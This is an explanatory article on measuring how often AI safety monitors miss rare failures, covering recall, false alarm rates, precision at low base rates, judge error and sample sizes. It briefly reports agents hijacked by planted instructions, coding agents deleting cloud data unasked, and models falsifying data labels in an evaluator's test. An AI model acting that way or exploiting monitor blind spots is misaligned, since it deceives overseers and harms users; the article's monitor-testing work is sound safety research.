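# Testing AI safety monitors for rare failures with sampled and generated cases

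## Rare failures, monitors and why ordinary tests miss them

A safety monitor is a program that watches an AI system and flags suspected failures. It may score the system's inputs, outputs or internal signals. A flag can send a case to a human reviewer, block an action or stop a vehicle. Developers add monitors because they cannot remove every failure before release. But monitors also fail, and developers who rely on them need to know how often. This is hard to measure when the system rarely fails, because there are few failures for the monitor to catch or miss.

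One example comes from language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a user's task by calling tools such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read, and the agent may then follow them. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, ran AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta's LlamaFirewall package, over recorded agent sessions. At each step, AlignmentCheck gives a second language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. If the answer is yes at any step, the monitor flags the session.

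Monitors for perception systems can be much simpler. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. It checks that, while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead of the car, the detector reports that pedestrian with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 scenarios with rain, fog, glare and half-hidden pedestrians, the detector failed its safety requirement 31 times, always without an error message. The monitor flagged 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover that mistake. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 scenarios of ordinary driving.

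### The basic terms

A rollout is one complete run of the system on one input, such as one agent session or one simulated drive. The failure event is the precisely stated outcome that counts as a failure. A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether a rollout contains the failure event. The operating distribution describes which inputs and situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs. The failure rate is the probability that a rollout under that distribution contains the failure event.

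Recall is the share of failures that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-failures that it flags. Yang and Wang's monitor flagged 29 of 31 failures, a recall of 93.5%, and had an observed false positive rate of zero.

Many monitors produce a score and flag a case when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Testers can set the threshold to reach a target recall or a target false positive rate. For their own trained detectors, Abbasi and colleagues chose the threshold that flags 80% of the attacks in the training data. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that flags images in which a detector has missed a person, with its threshold tuned to a false positive rate of 5% on a separate set of images.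 *TRIM* (2026), on a monitor for missed objects in laser-scanner data, reports the false alarms at a range of target recalls, which is more useful to a reader who has yet to choose a threshold.

The test distribution is the mix of cases that the test cases are drawn from, and it may deliberately differ from the operating distribution. Yang and Wang designed their hard scenarios to expose known weaknesses, so nobody should expect the detector to fail on 31% of real drives. Their recall figure comes from those hard scenarios, and their false-alarm figure comes from the ordinary ones.

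OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar case in a widely used product. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, OpenAI's automated grading scored a new version of its GPT-5 model as 92% compliant with the behaviour the company wanted. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to draw a bad response, and it warns that the remaining 8% does not represent the error rate in average traffic. It estimated that about 0.01% of messages in real traffic showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure that counts these messages whether or not the model replied well.

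### Two unknowns and their product

What a safety team most wants to know is the missed-failure rate: the probability that a rollout contains a failure which the monitor does not flag. It follows from the ordinary rule for the probability that two things happen together:

missed-failure rate = failure rate × miss rate = failure rate × (1 − recall)

The formula holds for any system and any monitor, provided that both factors refer to the operating distribution. Failures and misses need not be independent.

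That condition is easy to break. Suppose that three quarters of a system's failures are crude and the monitor flags 95% of them, while the rest are subtle and it flags 35%. Its overall recall is then 80%. A tester whose collection holds only crude failures will measure 95% recall and estimate that the monitor misses 5% of failures, a quarter of the true rate.

The failure rate and the miss rate also need different evidence. The failure rate depends on the AI system and how people use it, while the miss rate depends on how the monitor performs on that system's failures. If a tester runs 10,000 typical sessions and sees no failure, the failure rate is very unlikely to be as high as 1 in 1,000, but the tester has learned nothing about the miss rate because there were no failures to miss. A tester who writes 500 failures by hand can estimate the monitor's recall on those cases reasonably well,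 but can't tell how often similar failures occur.

### A worked example

Suppose a service handles 10 million sessions a week, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%.

With 10 million sessions a week and one failure per 100,000 sessions, the service has 100 failures a week. The monitor flags 80 of them and misses 20, so the missed-failure rate is 1 in 500,000 sessions. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 sessions without a failure, or about 100,000 false alarms. Precision, the share of flags that are real failures, is 80 ÷ 100,080, or about 0.08%. A reviewer would have to go through about 1,250 flagged sessions to find each real failure.

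If the false positive rate falls to 0.01% and everything else stays the same, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a week, and precision rises to 80 ÷ 1,080, or about 7%. The last row of the table gives both monitors' precision on a test set in which half the cases are failures.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a week | 100 | 100 |
| Failures flagged | 80 | 80 |
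| Failures missed | 20 | 20 |
| False alarms a week | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision in operation | about 0.08% | about 7% |
| Precision on a half-and-half test set | 98.8% | 99.99% |

The number of missed failures is the same in both columns because a lower false positive rate does not by itself catch more failures. But with fewer false alarms, a team can lower the threshold to raise recall. This is feasible at 1,000 false alarms a week but probably not at 100,000.

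On the half-and-half test set the two monitors look almost alike, though one of them would bury its reviewers. The reason is in the general formula for precision, which Abbasi and colleagues use to restate their results for different shares of attacks:

precision = (failure rate × recall) ÷ (failure rate × recall + (1 − failure rate) × false positive rate)

When failures are rare, a monitor's false alarms can far outnumber the real failures it catches. OpenAI compares this problem to medical screening, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

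### What ordinary tests leave out

The most obvious test is to have a judge check a random sample of real sessions, but most samples would contain no failures unless they were very large. At the failure rate above, a sample of 10,000 sessions contains 0.1 failures on average, and about nine in ten such samples contain none. Reviewing only the sessions the monitor flags won't reveal the failures it missed, because those are in the unflagged sessions. In the example with a 1% false positive rate, the 20 misses are among about 9.9 million unflagged sessions, or roughly one in 495,000.

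A small sample can also give a misleading false alarm rate, even though non-failures are plentiful. Yang and Wang saw no false alarms in their 100 ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that the actual rate could be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. With 10 million sessions a week, a 3.6% rate would mean about 360,000 false alarms a week.

Because failures are rare, testers usually build a test set with plenty of them. This is sensible, since recall is hard to measure any other way. But the tester then chooses the share of failures in the test set, and results that depend on that share do not carry over to real use. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of monitors and related tests on agent sessions. In test sets that mixed normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied the share.

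In their experiments, one detector had an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless session, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on how common attacks are, but precision does. With attacks at 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision moved between 0.039 and 0.117 as they changed the share of harmless sessions that closely resemble attacks. So the false positive rate, like recall, depends on the mix of cases used to measure it.

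AlignmentCheck did better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.930 when it ran on an openly available language model, but its precision at a 2% attack share was only 0.096. That share is 2,000 times the worked example's failure rate of 1 in 100,000. At that lower rate, about one alert in 19,000 would be true if recall and the false positive rate stayed the same.

Some evaluations now warn that precision on a balanced test set overstates precision in deployment. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, includes this warning and also reports precision for assumed shares of harmful text of 1%, 5% and 10%. These figures are easy to calculate once recall and the false positive rate are known. The missed-failure rate still requires an estimate of how often the system fails.

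### The three tasks of safety validation

Engineers who test cars and aircraft in simulation faced this problem well before anyone was monitoring chatbots. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the methods these engineers use. Cyber-physical systems are machines in which software and physical parts interact over time, and "black-box" means that the tester can run the system but does not reason about its internal workings.

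The survey's set-up starts with a safety property, a statement of what must never happen. For a system that keeps aircraft apart, it might be that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The simulator takes a sequence of disturbances, written x, such as sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft, and computes what follows, written f(x). Engineers also need a model p(x) of how likely each sequence is in the real environment, which they build from expert knowledge or from data. Corso and colleagues then define three tasks:

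1. Falsification: find any x for which f(x) violates the safety property.
2. Most-likely failure analysis: among all the x that lead to a violation, find the one with the highest p(x).
3. Failure probability estimation: compute the probability that an x drawn from p(x) leads to a violation.

Testing a monitor requires failure probability estimation, because the missed-failure rate is the failure probability of the AI system and its monitor taken together. This combined system fails only when the AI system fails and the monitor does not flag it. Recall, the probability of a flagged failure divided by the probability of any failure, comes from the same kind of estimate.

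Falsification alone cannot supply these numbers. One unflagged failure proves that recall is below 100%, and it may show engineers what to fix, as the statue did for Yang and Wang. It doesn't show whether the monitor misses one failure a year or twenty a week. Most-likely failure analysis is a little more informative because it takes frequency into account, but it returns a single case. If a system can fail in a thousand equally likely ways, that case accounts for 0.1% of the total. Both tasks are still useful to monitor testers, who need a source of failures to measure recall. However, a search returns the failures that are easiest for it to find, and their proportions may not match those in real use.

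Plain random sampling would eventually estimate the failure probability correctly, but Corso and colleagues point out that it takes a great many runs when failures are rare. They are therefore interested in importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the test and uses weights to correct for this. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation*, a plain-language account of the same methods, lists as an open problem how sure one can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure. Three of the survey's authors, including Kochenderfer, have since written the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* with Sydney Katz. It covers falsification, failure probability estimation, runtime monitoring and formal methods, including analysis of which states a system can reach. One bookseller lists the e-book for release on 10 November 2026.

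The survey's applications are mostly in driving and flight, such as following a lane, crossing an intersection or avoiding another aircraft. Researchers later applied the methods to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. For some queries, harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples, while safety evaluations usually draw only one or a few. Each estimate applies to a single query. To get an overall failure rate, a tester would still have to average the estimates over the queries people actually send, weighting each query by its frequency.

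## Defining the failure, the expected inputs and the monitor's score

Before drawing any test cases, a tester has to decide what counts as a failure, how to count failures, which inputs to expect and what score should trigger a flag. Some of these decisions can change a reported rate tenfold or more.

### A yes-or-no test on the whole rollout

The definition of a failure event should be precise enough that two judges who read the same rollout agree on whether the failure occurred. For example, "The conversation contains instructions that would produce chlorine gas if someone followed them" is much better than "The assistant gives dangerous advice", which is too vague. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write such a test as an indicator B, which is 1 when an output shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. The failure rate is then the average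 of B over rollouts.

Jones and colleagues used easily computed stand-ins for B. One checked whether the answer contained a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. This check always gives the same result on the same text, but it would also count an answer that warns people not to mix bleach with vinegar.

Some judges give a graded score, so the tester needs a cut-off. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and counted an answer as harmful at 0.75 or above. A cut-off of 0.5 would have given the same or higher harm rates from the same answers.

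The test is easiest to apply when a correct answer exists. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline of language-model agents that reads a chemical's page at the European Chemicals Agency and returns its official hazard statements. They counted a run as a failure if the returned set differed from the agency's record by even one statement, which a program can check without any judgement.

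For conversations, the judge usually needs to see the whole rollout. In its work on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI writes that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across messages. A judge that reads one message at a time may therefore pass every message in a conversation that fails as a whole.

Even experts may disagree about which responses are failures. When clinicians rated responses to sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases. That may be enough agreement to compare two models on hard conversations, but not to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, because the borderline cases on which experts split could easily outnumber the clear failures.

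### Messages, sessions and users

The same events give different rates depending on what the tester divides by. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For signs of emotional reliance on the chatbot, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of weekly users.

No fixed factor converts between the failure rate per message and the failure rate per session. A service with 1 million messages, in 50,000 sessions of 20 messages each, might have 100 harmful messages, a rate of 1 in 10,000 messages. If each harmful message is in a different session, 100 sessions fail, or 1 in 500. If the harmful messages come in bursts of ten, each within a single session, only 10 sessions fail, or 1 in 5,000.

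The best unit is usually the one at which the harm happens. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of views on Pinterest that go to content that breaks a policy. It counts views rather than posts because a post may have anywhere from no viewers to millions. It also describes measuring the share of daily users who saw at least one such post.

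The failure rate, the recall and the false positive rate must all use the same unit. For example, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of an agent's steps, with independent errors, will wrongly flag 4.9% of safe 50-step sessions if it flags a session whenever it flags any step.

The unit also determines how much evidence a test contains. Tunctürk and colleagues ran nine chemicals ten times each through three models, which gave 267 usable runs. They warn that repeated runs on one chemical are not independent, so the effective sample size is between 9 and 267. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 7 of 69 runs on chemicals with two or more hazard statements, and all 7 failures were on the same chemical. The estimated range for that model's overall failure probability was 8% to 13% when counted by run and 12% to 42% when counted by chemical.

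### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the system seldom produces it even on inputs that can trigger it. Jones and colleagues separate the two with the elicitation probability, p(x), the probability that one sampled output for the query x shows the failure. The failure rate is the average of p(x) over the operating distribution.

Two imaginary systems can have the same failure rate but fail in different ways. System A always fails on one input in 100,000 and never on the others, while system B fails on any input with probability 1 in 100,000. Both have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries. A tester who finds a bad input for system A can reproduce the failure at will and perhaps fix it, but system B has no such inputs to find.

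They also need different samples. For system A, the tester must draw many different inputs, and running each one twice adds nothing. For system B, the tester can take any ordinary input and run it again and again. Most real systems are somewhere in between, and the variance of the estimated failure rate covers all cases. With m inputs drawn at random and k outputs for each, it is

variance = [variance of p(x) + average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) ÷ k] ÷ m

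In system A the second term is zero, so only more inputs help. In system B the first term is zero, so only the total number of runs, m × k, matters. For a fixed total number of runs, sampling one output per fresh input is never worse than sampling several. Repeated outputs are worthwhile when new inputs are hard to obtain, or when the tester wants to know p(x) for a particular query.

Many perception networks always give the same output for the same image, so their failures are rare only when the inputs that cause them are rare. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can cause a failure on one run and not on another. *Estimating Tail Risks* put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests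 got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Testers who repeat a query still need varied inputs. The same researchers found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A tester who samples one wording 10,000 times can therefore estimate how often it produces a harmful answer, but may learn little about other users' wordings.

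### When the judge errs more often than the system fails

When failures are rare, a judge's false positives, like a monitor's, can outnumber the real failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches every failure but also labels 0.1% of safe rollouts as failures. Out of a million rollouts, it would flag the 10 real failures and about 1,000 safe rollouts, so the measured failure rate would be about 100 times too high.

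The judge's errors also lower the monitor's measured recall. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, whose false alarms are unrelated to the judge's errors, would flag 8 of the 10 real failures and about 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Its measured recall would then be 18 out of 1,010, or about 1.8%, instead of 80%.

Dobi and colleagues give the general relation:

measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

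Here r is the judge's recall and f is its false positive rate. When failures are rare, f affects the number of reported failures far more than r does. If the judge in the example found only 80% of real failures, it would report 1,008 failures instead of 1,010. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their judge, a language model, mainly for a low false positive rate while keeping its recall above a set level.

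Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for language-model judges, with r and f estimated from cases that people have also labelled. The correction works well for common failures, but for rare ones the tester has to know f almost perfectly. If the tester in the example puts f at 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the corrected failure rate is 11 times too high, and if the tester puts it at 0.11%, the corrected rate is negative. People would have to label about 10 million safe rollouts just to bring the standard error of f down to the size of the true failure rate.

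Negative rates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether language models recommended items that were missing from a catalogue. One film dataset had only three human labels for estimating one of the judge's error rates, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that corrected estimates can get much worse as the judge's quality falls, and it cites earlier epidemiology work in which corrected estimates had larger errors than raw ones.

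A better remedy for rare failures is to re-check every positive. In the example, a person reads 1,010 rollouts instead of a million and keeps the 10 real failures. This second check must be accurate, because a reviewer who wrongly confirms 1% of the false positives will add 10 false failures to the 10 real ones. If three such reviewers decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, they will wrongly confirm only about 0.3 on average. But independence is doubtful, since Dobi and colleagues report that their judge's false positives are mostly borderline content.

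Re-checking positives can't recover failures that the judge missed, and reviewers may wrongly dismiss some real ones. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-transaction agents that recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. On one set of conversations, it reported no failures. As the paper points out, no correction can turn that zero into an estimate, and only independent human labels could put a bound on the true rate. The judge should also work differently from the monitor. If both overlook the same failures, the recall calculation will omit them and make the monitor look better than it is.

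A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a failure event that a program can verify. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits set for a task, reports mechanically verified violations as a lower bound. It also gives a higher estimate that adds the violations found by a judge, which tends to flag too many. The range between the two is more informative than a single corrected number.

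### Writing down the operating distribution

Software engineers call a written description of the operating distribution an operational profile. Tunctürk and colleagues divide all possible inputs into non-overlapping categories, each containing inputs of about equal difficulty. The profile gives each category's share of use. The overall failure rate is the average of the categories' failure rates, weighted by these shares.

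The failure rate depends heavily on the share of each kind of input. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites GPT-4o's scores of 90.9% and 55.2% on two sets of reading questions. The model fails on 12.7% of questions if nine in ten come from the easier set, and the same model fails on 41.2% if nine in ten come from the harder set.

When usage logs exist, the tester can count. Let M be the number of logged sessions and m the number in a category. Tunctürk and colleagues put the expected share of that category between

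m ÷ (M + s) and (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

where s says how much weight to give to what the log might not show. With 10,000 sessions and s = 2, a category with 30 sessions gets a share of 0.30% to 0.32%. These are limits on the estimate, and chance could still put the true share outside them. A category with no sessions gets 0 to 0.02%. That sounds negligible, but if the system fails on a tenth of such sessions, they could add 2 failures per 100,000, twice the whole failure rate in the example above.

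The categories must be visible in the input. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted their test chemicals by the number of hazard statements, which is known only once someone has the right answer. They acknowledge that sorting a real log would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule. They had no log and assumed that 20% of uses would involve chemicals with one hazard statement and 80% would involve chemicals with more.

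A declared scope is often the only option before release. For a driving system, it may list road types, speeds and weather. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes conditions by weather, scene, time of day and image contrast. One typical case is a clear day on a city street. Such a list defines where the system may operate but doesn't include how often it will meet each condition. The tester has to add these frequencies, state their source and show how changing them affects the result.

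Public test sets are a weak substitute for logs of real use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) weights its categories by the sizes of benchmark datasets to demonstrate its method, but warns against treating such weights as suitable for real deployments. Logs have gaps too, since they may contain little data from some groups of users, and privacy rules may limit what the tester can see.

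Usage also changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) updates a usage profile after release by adding new counts to the old ones, and notes that this is slow. If a log holds a million sessions and a new use then makes up 1% of the next 100,000, its share of the combined log is only 0.09%. A tester who cares about new uses should therefore also look at recent sessions separately.

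### Setting the threshold on safe cases

The simplest sound way to set a monitor's threshold uses only safe cases. The tester scores safe cases that come from the operating distribution and were not used to train the monitor, then sets the threshold so that the share of scores above it equals the target false positive rate. With 10,000 safe sessions and a target of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. If the monitor scores each step, the tester should use the highest score in each session.

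Because ten sessions is a small sample, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With only 1,000 safe sessions, the threshold would depend on a single score. Having a person read the highest-scoring sessions also helps, because an unnoticed failure among them would push the threshold up.

Tuning on a mixture of safe cases and failures can go badly wrong. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied monitors that reject images which a neural network has probably misclassified. They first chose thresholds to maximise F1, a common measure that combines precision and recall:

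F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In 116 of 864 experiments, the resulting monitor rejected every image. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the unequal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions in the tuning data. If 80% of the tuning cases are failures, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.89. A monitor that flags 75% of failures with no false alarms is clearly more useful, but its F1 is only 0.86.

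A fixed false positive rate doesn't depend on the share of failures, so this can't happen. But it doesn't guarantee any particular recall, so the tester still has to measure recall on failures without changing the threshold.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Recall and the false positive rate treat all failures as equally bad and all false alarms as equally costly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that take consequences into account. For each input, they add up how safe the following states are, which gives a safety return S. They do the same for progress on the system's task, which gives a mission return M. The measures are averages over the operating distribution:

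safety gain = average of [S with the monitor − S without it]

residual hazard = average of [S with perfect predictions − S with the monitor]

availability cost = average of [M without the monitor − M with it]

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest case, S is 0 for an unflagged failure and 1 otherwise, and M is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then the failure rate times recall. Residual hazard is the share of all rollouts that are missed failures, and availability cost is the share that are false alarms.

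Guerin and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector and automatic emergency braking. In each run, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran 53 simulations with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare and noise. They evaluated the same monitor once by counting the detector's errors in individual frames, and once by measuring collisions and the time the car spent moving.

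| What the evaluation counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when scored on detector errors, since it catches about three quarters of them and rarely interferes when the detector is right. But it prevents only half of the collisions, and the car loses 80% of its driving time.

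The time was lost mainly because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. A few false alarms among 220 frames barely affect a frame-by-frame count, but a single early one can eliminate nearly all of the driving time. The size of the loss depends on this assumption, since a real car could drive on after a false alarm. It also depends on the mix of runs, because the researchers injected image faults and the monitor's contrast check was meant to react to some of them. The accident figures are even less certain because they rest on only about eight accidents (15% of the runs), of which the monitor prevented about four.

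## How many samples direct testing needs

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to judge a random sample of rollouts and count the failures. The result is easy to defend, but the method requires many rollouts.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the failure rate is p and the rollouts are independent. Each rollout avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so the chance of seeing no failure in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a tester who has seen none rules out any p that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

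upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 2,000 clean rollouts, the limit is 0.15%. On a service with 10 million sessions a week, that would still allow 15,000 failures.

A clean test of this size also can't distinguish good systems from better ones, because a system that fails once in 100,000 rollouts passes 98% of the time and one that fails once in a million passes 99.8% of the time. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report this problem with a coding model tested before and after extra training on secure code. Two thousand rollouts of each version typically showed no failure, and confirming that the training had helped took a few hundred thousand rollouts in total.

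To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 rollouts with no failures. A system is likely to pass this test only if its true failure rate is well below the target. With a true rate of 1 in 200,000, it has only a 22% chance of producing no failures, and with a rate of 1 in a million, the chance is 74%. If one failure occurs, the tester can still claim an upper limit of about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of rollouts. For example, one failure in 300,000 rollouts supports a claim that the rate is below 1 in 63,000.

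These limits assume that the developer did not use the test cases to improve the system. If a developer finds three failures in 2,000 prompts, trains the system to fix them and reruns the same prompts, finding no failures the second time mostly shows that the training worked on those three prompts.

### Measuring the rate itself

An upper limit may be enough for a release decision, but comparing systems or calculating a missed-failure rate takes an actual estimate. In n rollouts, the expected number of failures is np, and its standard deviation is the square root of np(1 − p), which is almost exactly √(np) when p is small. Dividing the standard deviation by the expected number gives the relative error:

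relative error = 1 ÷ √(np)

The precision of the estimated failure rate depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires 100 failures, which takes 10 million rollouts on average when the failure rate is 1 in 100,000.

| Failure rate | Clean rollouts needed to rule out a higher rate | Rollouts needed for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
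| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so even 10 million rollouts give the rate only to within about 20%. A rougher estimate is often enough. Ten failures in a million rollouts give an interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 failures per 100,000, which shows the rate's order of magnitude.

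Running 10 million rollouts is expensive but possible for a large developer. Judging them is harder, because human reviewers who spent five minutes on each rollout would need about 830,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. A language-model judge is far quicker, but someone would still have to re-check the rollouts it flags.

### Driving to prove a car safe

The classic calculation of this kind comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, Kalra and Paddock calculated that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour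 would take about 12.5 years.

That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.

Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the formula above, that record was compatible with up to 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock point out that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure how safe they are.

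They conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries. AI developers have an advantage over carmakers because they can run many copies of a system at once. But they replace their systems often, and failure-free rollouts of one version are weak evidence about the next.

### Recall needs failures

Only failures count towards recall. If a test contains F failures and the monitor flags them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/F). With 30 failures, the limit is 9.5%, so a monitor with a perfect score may miss nearly one failure in ten. The monitor must catch all of 59 failures to lower the limit to 5%, and all of 299 to lower it to 1%.

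At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, random sampling needs about 3 million rollouts to collect 30 failures and 30 million to collect 299. When the monitor misses some of them, the standard error of its measured recall is

standard error = √(recall × (1 − recall) ÷ F)

For a monitor with a true recall of 80%, a tester needs about 61 failures to measure recall to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, and about 246 to get within five. Collecting 246 failures would take roughly 25 million rollouts.

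A tester could also count missed failures directly instead of estimating recall. The monitor in the running example misses one failure per 500,000 sessions, so estimating that rate with a relative error of 10% would require judging 50 million sessions, which is all of the service's traffic for five weeks.

Published tests of monitors are usually much smaller than this. The pedestrian monitor that Yang and Wang built with their FAME framework caught 29 of 31 failures. An exact 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 79% to 99%, so the monitor could miss more than one failure in five or fewer than one in 100.

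Yang and Wang's upper limit on the false positive rate is 3.6%, whereas the simple formula, 3 ÷ n, gives 3.0% for 100 scenarios without a false alarm. Their limit is higher because they used a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% error probability on each side instead of 5% on one. With no false alarms, this gives an upper limit of about 3.7 ÷ n. Even by the simple formula, demonstrating a false positive rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 ordinary scenarios without a false alarm.

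Both intervals account only for chance. The monitor missed only pedestrians that the detector had labelled as something else, so its recall on real roads would depend heavily on how often the detector makes that mistake. The hand-designed scenarios are poor evidence of that rate. Yang and Wang tuned the monitor's thresholds on ordinary and difficult data. If those data included any of the test scenarios, the uncertainty is greater than the intervals show.

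### What system cards report

AI developers publish counts of rare behaviour in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports counts from an unusually large sample of 54,218 past tasks in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation and had the new model write the last turn, while another model simulated any tool responses. A monitor then graded the result for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

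Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The 95% interval for Astra's rate is about 0.043% to 0.088%. OpenAI reports a 53% drop from Sol to Astra. If we treat the two runs as independent, the data are consistent with a drop of 30% to 69%. This is good evidence that Astra's flag rate is lower, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

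The monitor flagged neither model at severity 4, the level for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The 95% upper limit on the flag rate is therefore about 1 in 18,000 tasks. If the monitor caught only half of such behaviour, the limit on the behaviour itself would be about 1 in 9,000. OpenAI says that severity 4 has only ever come up as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor, so there is no record of how well the monitor catches real cases. Each trial is also a single turn, and a long session gives the model many more chances to misbehave.

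The same card reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models and checked whether they falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. At that rate, if Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Apollo then ran 20,000 more trials with prompts that explained the harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference. The 95% upper limit on the falsification rate with these prompts is 0.015%.

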